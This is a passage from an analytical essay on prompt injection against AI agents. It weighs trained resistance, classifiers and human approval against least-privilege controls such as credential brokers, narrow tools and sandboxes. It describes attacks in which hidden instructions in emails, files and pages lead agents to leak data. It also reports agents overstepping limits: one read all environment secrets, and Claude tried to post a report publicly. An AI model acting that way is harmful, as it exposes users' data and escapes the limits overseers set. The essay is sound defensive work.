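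Meged's view therefore holds up fairly well if "removing a permission" means that the software enforces the removal. This doesn't make injection a minor part of the problem, since a model that ignored the attacker's text would also have prevented all these losses. Cline also fits his description less neatly than his own cases do, because its maintainers had given a shell to an agent that anyone could address, and its harness had not misjudged a command as safe.

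Meged also objects to how vendors pay for such findings. He argues that by rewarding each bug individually, they treat it as separate and closed, even when one researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design.

### How much case reports can tell

The four cases show that attackers can use text they supply to steal data or credentials in products that people use, and that these attacks can get past a classifier, a secret scanner and a network filter. The vendors' confirmations and patches make this hard to dispute.

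The reports do not show how often such attacks succeed. Researchers publish the attack that worked, usually after refining it, and seldom count the failures. Khan refers to "all test attempts" without saying how many there were. The products also ran on older models. EchoLeak, for example, worked on a version of Copilot built on GPT-4. Controlled tests on newer models are better evidence of how much resistance has improved.

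Severity scores mostly describe how an attack works and what it could damage, so they don't supply the missing rate. They also depend on who assigns them. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A vendor's statement that it knows of no victims is useful but limited evidence, because some thefts leave little for a victim to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes another research attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search the web and a connected Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. Microsoft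 ran Copilot's servers, so it could look for signs of EchoLeak more easily than its customers could.

### Criminal use in 2026

Public evidence that criminals profit from these attacks is thin. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to use against AI agents, but developing such tools is not evidence of having stolen anything with them. When Novee's findings became public, PointGuard AI noted no confirmed widespread exploitation of them.

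In the Cline case, an outsider did reach real users. The AI Incident Database lists the release as an incident and includes Khan's statement that he did not test on Cline's own project. Bargury is confident that the intruder was a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, but The Hacker News wrote that nobody knew who was responsible or what they wanted. The intruder's account had tried a different attack the day before on a project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters to test. The program it added to Cline was harmless, which fits Bargury's explanation, but bug hunters who follow the usual rules don't install software on strangers' computers, so the motive remains uncertain.

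The intruder could have done far more harm by publishing a malicious version of Cline's editor extension, which runs with the developer's own permissions and updates automatically for many users. The same attack could have exposed the publishing tokens until Cline replaced them on 9 February, 12 days after the hostile issue appeared. Cline later checked every release from that period and found no unauthorised version of the extension.

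## Whether trained resistance and review of actions are enough

Designing for the worst case makes an assistant less useful. Removing its ability to send email prevents it from leaking mail that way, but also from replying to messages. If current models refuse nearly every injection, and a second check stops most of the remaining harmful actions, a developer who removes useful tools may be giving them up to prevent something that almost never happens. Companies tolerate small risks elsewhere, such as when they let employees open attachments from strangers even though a few carry malware.

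This objection became much stronger during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a similar test in which the attacker succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted such results with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Cat Wu of Anthropic went further, saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

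### What people approve

Coding agents have traditionally asked the user before running a risky command. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts with auto mode as the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. The AI Now Institute had attacked auto mode a month earlier. Auto mode sends each tool call to a classifier that tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Separate probes scan tool results for hostile instructions and add a warning to the context when they find something suspicious. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

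Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a good case that asking users to approve commands had stopped working. Users approved 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but many users had also stopped reading prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

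To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

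Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table shows that adding routine human approval to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Fatigue seems to be part of the reason, since testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

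The study may underestimate how well people review commands. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and someone working on a live database might read more carefully. The study also doesn't show how many harmless commands the classifier would block, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything in practice, since the payroll company Gusto found at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions. But the study used plainly dangerous commands, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look routine.

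Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because people who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks, and flagged sessions are not typical. Both results support Anthropic's main claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, but they do not show whether it is safe enough to replace limits on what an agent can reach.

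### No successes in 720 attempts

The most direct evidence on prompt injection comes from Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic paid to test Claude Code and Codex in July 2026. The company used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. In a real deployment, a successful attack would have led to an action the user could not undo, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud.

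| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | Not given | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Full Access mode | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

These are impressive results for Claude, and some design choices make them more credible. Both products used the same browser tools, and Anthropic could not train on the scenarios. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than any of the models tested. It is hard to tell which company that choice favoured. Attacks tuned to one Claude model might transfer more easily to later ones, but Anthropic has also had time to fix weaknesses that the older model shared with its successors. The comparison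 will become outdated sooner than the Claude result, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

The test provides little evidence about how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without any permission checks, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. In Codex, where attacks got past the model more often, review cut the number of successful attacks by 69%.

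Anthropic's own browser test shows more clearly what the extra checks contribute. Professional testers supplied the attacks, and each of 129 scenarios allowed ten attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.8 using extended thinking, in which a model reasons before it answers, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. For Opus 5, the success rate fell from 3.70% to zero. Mythos 5, a more capable model, was almost as easy to attack without safeguards as Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 29.7%, although its rate in a coding test was only 0.45%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists attacks in one kind of task will resist them in another.

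Auto mode's classifier did worse when Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo kept part of the attack set hidden, and on that part the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

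### What zero successes can establish

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If n attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If the 720 attempts were independent, any success rate above 0.42% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.42% is the upper bound. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If an attack that fails once in a scenario always fails there, the nine repeats add no information, and the bound from 72 scenarios is 4.1%, about ten times as high.

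Repeating an attack adds some information, because models choose their words partly at random and the same attack can fail on one run and work on the next. But results from the system card suggest that repeats add much less than new scenarios do. In the test of Opus 5 in a graphical interface with extended thinking, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in the same scenario. The 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios all failed, so a test limited to those scenarios would have found no successful attacks.

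The more optimistic figure of 0.42% would still be a very good result. For most purposes, though, the larger problem is that both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs used. The calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of what an agent will face, but attackers look for an attack that works rather than choosing one at random.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this difference matters by designing attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the promising ones to write the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break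 the defences by hand.

The results for prompt injection were poor across very different designs:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show the model what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
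| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to detect hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against the first two defences as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Training on known attacks had taught the model to recognise those attacks but had not protected it from new ones. On a subset of scenarios that both human attackers and the automated search tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

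Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and let some of them see the confidence score of the detector they were trying to fool, because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They didn't test auto mode or the 2026 models, and breaking twelve defences doesn't prove that others will fail. But their results show that a near-zero score against fixed attacks has been a bad guide to what a determined attacker can do. Anthropic is aware of this. Nicholas Carlini, one of the paper's main contributors, also contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode, and the Opus 5 system card warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

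Later evidence is more encouraging, with one study finding that training helped against people who adapted their attacks, though it didn't stop them. Guo and colleagues asked 127 remote workers to keep refining their attacks on GPT-5-Mini, and these succeeded 36.2% of the time. After the model was trained on conflicts between instructions, the rate was 11.7%, and adding a program that checked the model's output reduced it to 7.1%.

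The largest independent test is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the AI companies and with British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and usually also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

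Only 0.5% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers had at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as a forecast for real products. The models also ran without the extra checks of a product like Claude Code, and most have since been replaced by better ones.

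In a coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Turning on the probes reduced this to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment and can't try 200 times without someone noticing. That applies to attacks on the victim's own agent, but an attacker can practise on their own Claude Code account, where only Anthropic could notice. The attacker can't copy the victim's files, settings and task, so an attack that works on their own account may fail against the victim's agent.

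In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, reported that an attack he designed for auto mode ran his code in 60 to 80% of a small number of trials. According to the Russian security magazine Хакер, in *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026), he ran three variants five times each. That is too few runs to estimate the success rate reliably, but enough to show that the attack worked repeatedly.

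This doesn't strictly contradict the Trajectory Labs result. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison accepts a reader's point that the attack is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. The distinction makes little difference to the computer's owner, but it shows that a model can learn to ignore hostile instructions and still run hostile code.

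According to Хакер, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as intended and was a convenient way to assess risk automatically, not a complete security mechanism. Anthropic also writes in its own article that auto mode relies on classification "and therefore does not eliminate risk".

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He describes a library whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a program that secretly steals data, and then run the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

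### Many attempts

Low success rates matter less when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, which would be a low rate for most products. A hundred attempts give the attacker a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a thousand give 63%, and ten thousand make success practically certain. If a better model lowers p to 0.01%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. This helps if each attempt costs money or risks detection, but it helps less if an attempt is an automated email.

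The two bounds on the Trajectory Labs result leave a wide range of possible risk. By the same formula, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 167 attempts if the success rate per attempt is 0.42%, and after 17 if it is 4.1%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and this usually makes the formula too pessimistic. When some attacks nearly always fail and others often work, repeating a bad one doesn't help. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition against models without its added safeguards and estimated the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the one-attempt rates, which Anthropic has rounded:

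| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it doesn't account for what attackers learn. They can reuse an attack that has worked, so an attacker who needed thousands of attempts to succeed once may need only one or two to succeed again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again on the same model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time against each of the other models in the competition.

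The n attempts also don't all have to target one victim. An attacker can write hostile text once, on a popular web page, and it reaches every agent that reads the page. A company with a small number of agents can reasonably conclude that it will probably be fine, but the vendor can't conclude that all its customers will be, because its model reads millions of pages a day for them.

### Lowering the chance and lowering the loss

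Training, probes and classifiers make an attack less likely to succeed, while removing a password or a tool reduces the loss if one does. Auto mode's "hard denies" lower the chance of a loss but do not limit its size. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data theft, but this rule applies only if the classifier first recognises an action as theft.

The appliance company's assistant gives a sense of how the two compare. Suppose it receives 1,000 hostile tickets in a year, each with the same independent chance of success, and that the first success discloses all 40,000 customer records. Alternatively, suppose the company arranges that no ticket can open more than ten records. The expected number of records lost is then:

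| | 1% of attacks succeed | 0.1% of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A success discloses every record | About 40,000 | About 25,300 |
| A success discloses at most ten records | At most 100 | At most 10 |

Making the model ten times harder to attack saves the first company only about a third of its records on average, because an attack is still likely to succeed at least once, and one success is enough to lose them all. To get the expected loss down to 100 records without a cap, the company would need attacks to succeed only about once in 400,000 attempts. Confirming that rate would be hard, because by the formula for the upper bound it would take about 1.2 million independent attempts without a success. With the cap, the company gets the same result from a model that fails one time in a hundred, and it can check the cap by testing its database permissions.

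Improving the model becomes more valuable once the damage from an attack is capped. Each successful attack then does a similar amount of damage, so a tenfold drop in the success rate cuts the expected loss tenfold. This is normally the case when losses are small and recoverable, such as a mislabelled ticket or a damaged file that the company can restore from a backup. If a mistake takes someone ten minutes to fix, a developer may sensibly rely on a good model and accept a few failures.

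Trained resistance matters more when the task requires access that an attacker could misuse, as with an assistant that summarises mail, because the developer can't remove that access without making the product useless. It also helps against misleading answers, such as an inflated score for a doctored CV, which limits on tools don't prevent.

Broader access also has benefits. According to Anthropic, users at companies that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although those users may already have differed from others. Auto mode's checks also catch errors that don't involve an attacker. When Claude failed to upload a report to one of Anthropic's internal drives, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked it.

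Limiting losses deserves priority when a single successful attack would do lasting damage, when an attacker can easily keep trying, or when nobody has a trustworthy estimate of p, as is usual with a new product or a new kind of attack. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if misused, and Rehberger recommends isolating agents and restricting their network connections. Developers can take both measures and still use auto mode.

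Human review can still help if people are asked for it rarely. In one study, people missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were answering a long series of routine prompts and did worse as the series went on. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, so the gap doesn't show that people would notice an attack in a plan, but it does suggest that they read plans. A developer who wants a person to guard an important action should probably ask that person to review very little else.

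## Least privilege for secrets, credentials and code

The cap of ten records in the last example works only if software outside the model enforces it. Such limits apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege.

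Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles help explain earlier failures. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, perhaps unnoticed. Lists of forbidden commands fail in this second way. "Complete mediation" means checking every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an old check. The coding agents that Mindgard tested did this when they relied on an old approval to load files that had since changed.

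### A rule for models

The word "job" leaves room for argument. A support assistant's job, taken as a whole, is to answer 40,000 customers, so a developer could say that it needs 40,000 records. The threat model gives a tighter limit. Let A be the authority of one session, meaning everything the assistant can read, change or send while it handles one task, including whatever is already in its context. Let R(a) be what a person a, who wrote some of the text in that context, could do without the assistant. On the worst-case assumption, a can use everything in A, so a gains whatever part of A lies outside R(a). Nobody gains anything if

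> A ⊆ R(a) for every author a with text in the context.

A session should have no more authority than the least trusted author of its input already has. A customer who takes over a session limited to their own record gains no access they didn't already have. If a session handles tickets from two customers, it should be able to do only what both customers are allowed to do, so it can't open either customer's record. Each ticket therefore needs its own session.

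The blog post *AI Agents Security* proposes nearly the same rule for online shops. It treats the agent as an untrusted outsider with the same access as the user it represents. If a user talks the agent into requesting a neighbour's orders, the server should refuse, just as it would if the user had edited the customer number in a web address. However, the post considers only the user, and the agent may also read text written by other people.

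Some systems, such as an assistant that reads email from strangers, need more authority than the rule allows. For many others, four measures can make a session comply with the rule or come close.

### Credential brokers

Keys stored where a model can read them may leak even when nobody is attacking. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from a November report by NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file, so it read all the variables set on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for production systems and tokens for HR software. Past warnings did not prevent this because the assistant had no memory of them.

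This account comes from a vendor that sells products to address the problem, and it relies at least partly on the assistant's own description of what it had done. The mechanism is still plausible, because a task that needs one setting gives the model a reason to open the file, and everything else in the file then enters the context.

A credential broker keeps keys out of such files. It is a separate program that holds the keys and makes requests on the model's behalf, and it runs outside the environment where the model's code runs. For example, the model asks for the status of an order without supplying a password. The broker checks whether this session may make the request, adds the password, sends the request to the database and returns only the answer. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this design, partly because one program can then restrict where requests go and log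 them all.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that runs agents for other companies. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to use an injection to persuade Claude to read its own environment. With those credentials, the attacker could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic later moved most credentials to a vault outside the container. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy (a program that passes requests between two others) looks up the session's credential and contacts the outside service. Neither Claude nor the harness receives the credential.

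A broker also has to control where it sends each secret. If it added the database password to any request, an attacker could have the model send a request to the attacker's own server, and the broker would deliver the password there. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, each access token in a vault is tied to one tool server's address. Anthropic lets developers limit a stored secret to certain hosts or leave it unrestricted. The service can insert an unrestricted secret into requests to any host that the session's network rules permit, so this setting is safe only if all of those hosts are safe.

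These precautions stop an attacker from stealing the key and using it later from another computer. But the attacker can still misuse the key during the session, because the broker adds it to every request it allows.

A broker is also an attractive target, because it holds many keys. Hartman, who teaches at the security training organisation SANS, gives the example of LiteLLM in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. Companies use LiteLLM to route requests to language models, and it holds their keys for dozens of AI services. Attackers compromised it in March 2026 and collected cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman proposes splitting the broker into one part that decides whether to grant a request but holds no keys, and another that holds the keys but acts only on signed approvals. An attacker would then have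 to compromise both parts. This applies another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege.

### Short-lived credentials for one user and one task

A database password may give access to everything for years, but a broker can instead issue a token that gives access to one thing for a minute. Hartman's example is an agent that monitors a company's cloud servers. It reads performance figures, queries a database, files a ticket if something looks wrong and alerts the staff on duty. Such an agent would usually hold long-lived credentials for all four services, but Hartman's holds none. When it needs the performance figures, it identifies itself to the broker and gets a token that can only read those figures and expires after 60 seconds. The token also works only with the agent's cryptographic identity, so a copy would be useless to anyone else.

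Attackers can use a stolen credential quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked secret and signed in with it. The agent began to copy data from the victim's key store five minutes after the search started. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, it corrected them in about 28 seconds. A token that expired after a minute would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it, but one that lasted a working day might still have worked.

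Token expiry gives much less protection against an attacker who already controls the model, because the model can use the token at once. Hartman's claim that a hijacked agent would have only the token for performance figures, and could not reach the database because that token would not exist yet, seems too optimistic. The agent is supposed to query the database next, so it can request that token too, and Hartman's broker approves low-risk, pre-authorised requests automatically. To stop the attack, the broker would have to notice something unusual about the request. Hartman wants it to compare requests with the agent's normal behaviour and to require a person's approval for riskier ones, but the design is an early draft of a proposed standard and he reports no tests of it. A firmer limit is to fix the available tokens from the user's original request, before the model reads any untrusted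 text.

The limit to one user is therefore more valuable than the short lifetime. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how a developer registers each user's credentials once and chooses the right set when a session starts, so an agent that works for Alice never has access to Bob's. This protection depends on the developer's software choosing Alice's vault for her sessions. The vaults also belong to a whole workspace, and Anthropic warns developers about anyone else who has a key to it.

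Many companies don't apply least privilege to their agents. In data that Nudge Security collected from its customers, agents often ran on the credentials of the employee who had created them, so an agent built by a sales manager could reach whatever the manager could (Help Net Security, *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, 2026). The logs then show the employee's name, which makes it hard to tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Nudge sells software for finding such agents, and its customers may not be typical.

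Anthropic decided against relying on narrow tokens alone for Managed Agents, because that approach assumes the model can't do much with a narrow token, and models keep getting more capable. This is a reason to hide the token from the model as well as limit its permissions.

### Narrow tools

A tool that runs any SQL command gives the model the full authority of the database account. Most support questions need only a few operations, and a developer can write a function for each. A function for order status might accept an order number and return that order's date and delivery status. Even if an attacker chooses the input, the function can't delete a table or list every customer.

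The function also has to check that the order belongs to the customer. The harness must pass it the customer's identity from the login, rather than letting the model supply it. If the model supplies both the customer number and the order number, an attacker can choose both. Quarkslab's medical assistant originally had this flaw.

Saltzer and Schroeder call such a design a protected subsystem, a set of procedures that has sole access to some data and that other programs can call only at designated entry points. The model can choose which entry point to call and with what input, but it can't reach the data any other way. Many databases can also restrict an account to certain rows, so that a mistake in the function doesn't expose everyone's data.

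*AI Agents Security* likewise recommends limiting what a tool returns. A shop's agent may need to know whether a drill is in stock, but it doesn't need the warehouse stock count, which customers can't see. The post also recommends enforcing business rules in the tool. If a customer under 18 asks for alcohol, the function that adds items to the basket should refuse, regardless of the model's output.

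One of the three principles for agents in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) is a broader version of this idea. An agent's powers must be limited to match its purpose and how much risk its user accepts. A research agent should not be able to change financial accounts. A general-purpose agent should have only the permissions relevant to the current request, so it could not delete files while helping with creative writing. Díaz, Kern and Olive also want agents to be unable to raise their own privileges, and users to be able to inspect and withdraw the permissions they have granted.

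A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, would enforce many of these limits. It intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In one example it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks about those between $100 and $500. The paper, from May 2025, describes an approach and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how fully Google's products follow that approach. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that policies for a large range of actions are hard to write. When a model sends an email after reading a document, for example, a simple rule can't distinguish what the user wanted from theft.

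An attacker can still misuse narrow tools to do whatever they permit. If an assistant has a function that cancels the customer's own order, a hostile instruction in a product review it reads could make it call that function. A tool may also do more than its developer intended, as Antigravity's file search did.

### Sandboxes

Some tasks require the model to run code that it writes itself. If a customer uploads a spreadsheet of dishwasher readings, developers cannot write a function in advance for every calculation the analysis might need. A sandbox lets the model run its own program while the operating system or a virtual machine limits what the program can access.

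Anthropic's deployment guide compares four ways to build one. They differ mainly in how the program reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices.

| Technology | How it isolates a program | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | The operating system blocks files and network addresses outside a permitted list | Very low |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the machine's kernel | Low |
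| gVisor | A separate layer handles most requests before they reach the kernel | Almost none for pure calculation, but up to 10 to 200 times slower for heavy opening and closing of files |
| Virtual machine | The program gets a kernel of its own | High in general, although one lightweight type starts in under 125 milliseconds |

*How we contain Claude across products* describes how Anthropic uses three of these approaches in its own products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. Claude Code, which has to work on a developer's own files, has an optional sandbox on the developer's computer that allows writing only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for people who may not know how to program, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only Claude's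 own settings and the folders the user has selected, while the user's credentials stay outside it.

In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary request between colleagues, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Its set-up steps included a request to read the computer's saved cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training to resist hostile web pages helped little, because the instruction came from the user. Running Claude in a sandbox that lacked either the credentials file or a network connection would have prevented the leak.

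A sandbox does not protect anything the developer puts inside it. Anthropic warns that a code folder often contains passwords, cloud keys and tokens for publishing software, and that making the folder read-only doesn't help because the attacker only needs to read these secrets. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists the same gap in a layered design for coding agents, where the agent's file reader can bring a secret from the project into the context.

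Deleting the secret from the current files may not be enough either. Help Net Security reports that the security company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated code project and had an attack agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight, including a cloud key that had been added in one change and deleted in the next but remained in the project's history. A developer who copies only the source files into the sandbox, as Anthropic suggests, also leaves out that history.

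An attacker can also steal data through network connections that the system permits. Cowork's virtual machine could connect to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them to work. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. It also concluded that permission to contact a site amounts to permission to use every function the site offers.

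Anthropic found that established sandbox software held up well in its products, and that the failures occurred in parts it had built itself, such as this filter. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small and simple also applies to brokers and policy engines, since companies often write their own.

### The support assistant redesigned

The appliance company's assistant started with a database password in its instructions and permission to run any Python code on the company's server. The company can remove this access in stages.

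**Identifying the customer.** Customers must log in before they send a ticket, and the harness attaches their customer number from the login. A name or email address in the ticket's text doesn't prove who sent it. If the company also accepts tickets by email, where senders can forge their address, the sessions that handle them should have access only to what an anonymous visitor could see. The harness starts each ticket with an empty context and no notes from other customers' tickets. This step alone doesn't reduce the attacker's access, but the later steps depend on it.

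The company moves the password to a broker on another machine, because Python running on the same server might be able to open the broker's files. It also changes the old password, since earlier conversations may contain it. The ticket can no longer expose the password, but a program can still request all 40,000 records from the broker while the session lasts.

For each ticket, the broker issues a credential that can only read one customer's record and expires when the ticket closes. The database therefore rejects any request for another customer's record and any attempt to delete or change an order.

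The developer replaces the queries with functions that the model can call to look up an order, check a warranty and request a repair. Each function takes the customer number from the harness. The repair function checks that the customer owns the appliance and that no repair is already open.

Python code now runs in an empty sandbox with no network access, and the harness deletes the sandbox after each ticket. If a calculation needs the customer's record, the harness copies in only that record.

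| After this change | Customer records one ticket can open | Other access that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 40,000 | The password, changes to any order, the server's files, later tickets |
| Customer identified, empty context for each ticket | 40,000 | The same, since Python can still write to the server |
| Password moved to a broker | 40,000 during the session | Changes to any order, the server's files, later tickets |
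| Credential limited to one customer | 1 | The server's files, machines it can connect to, later tickets |
| Queries replaced by functions | 1 | The same, plus repair requests for the customer's own appliances |
| Python isolated | 1 | Repair requests, some processor time |

The only record still exposed is the attacker's own. As long as the login, database permissions and sandbox work, the expected loss of other customers' records is zero, however often attacks succeed. These controls can fail too, but engineers can test them directly.

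The result depends on who wrote the record. If it includes a gift message from another customer, that customer is also an author of the context, but has no right to see the recipient's address or to order a repair. Under the rule, the harness should leave the message out of any session that can do either.

The redesign also protects only this assistant. If a manager asks a different assistant to summarise the week's complaints, that assistant will read the hostile ticket too. If it follows the ticket's instructions, the attacker can exploit its much broader access, which covers all 40,000 records.

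### What the limits cost

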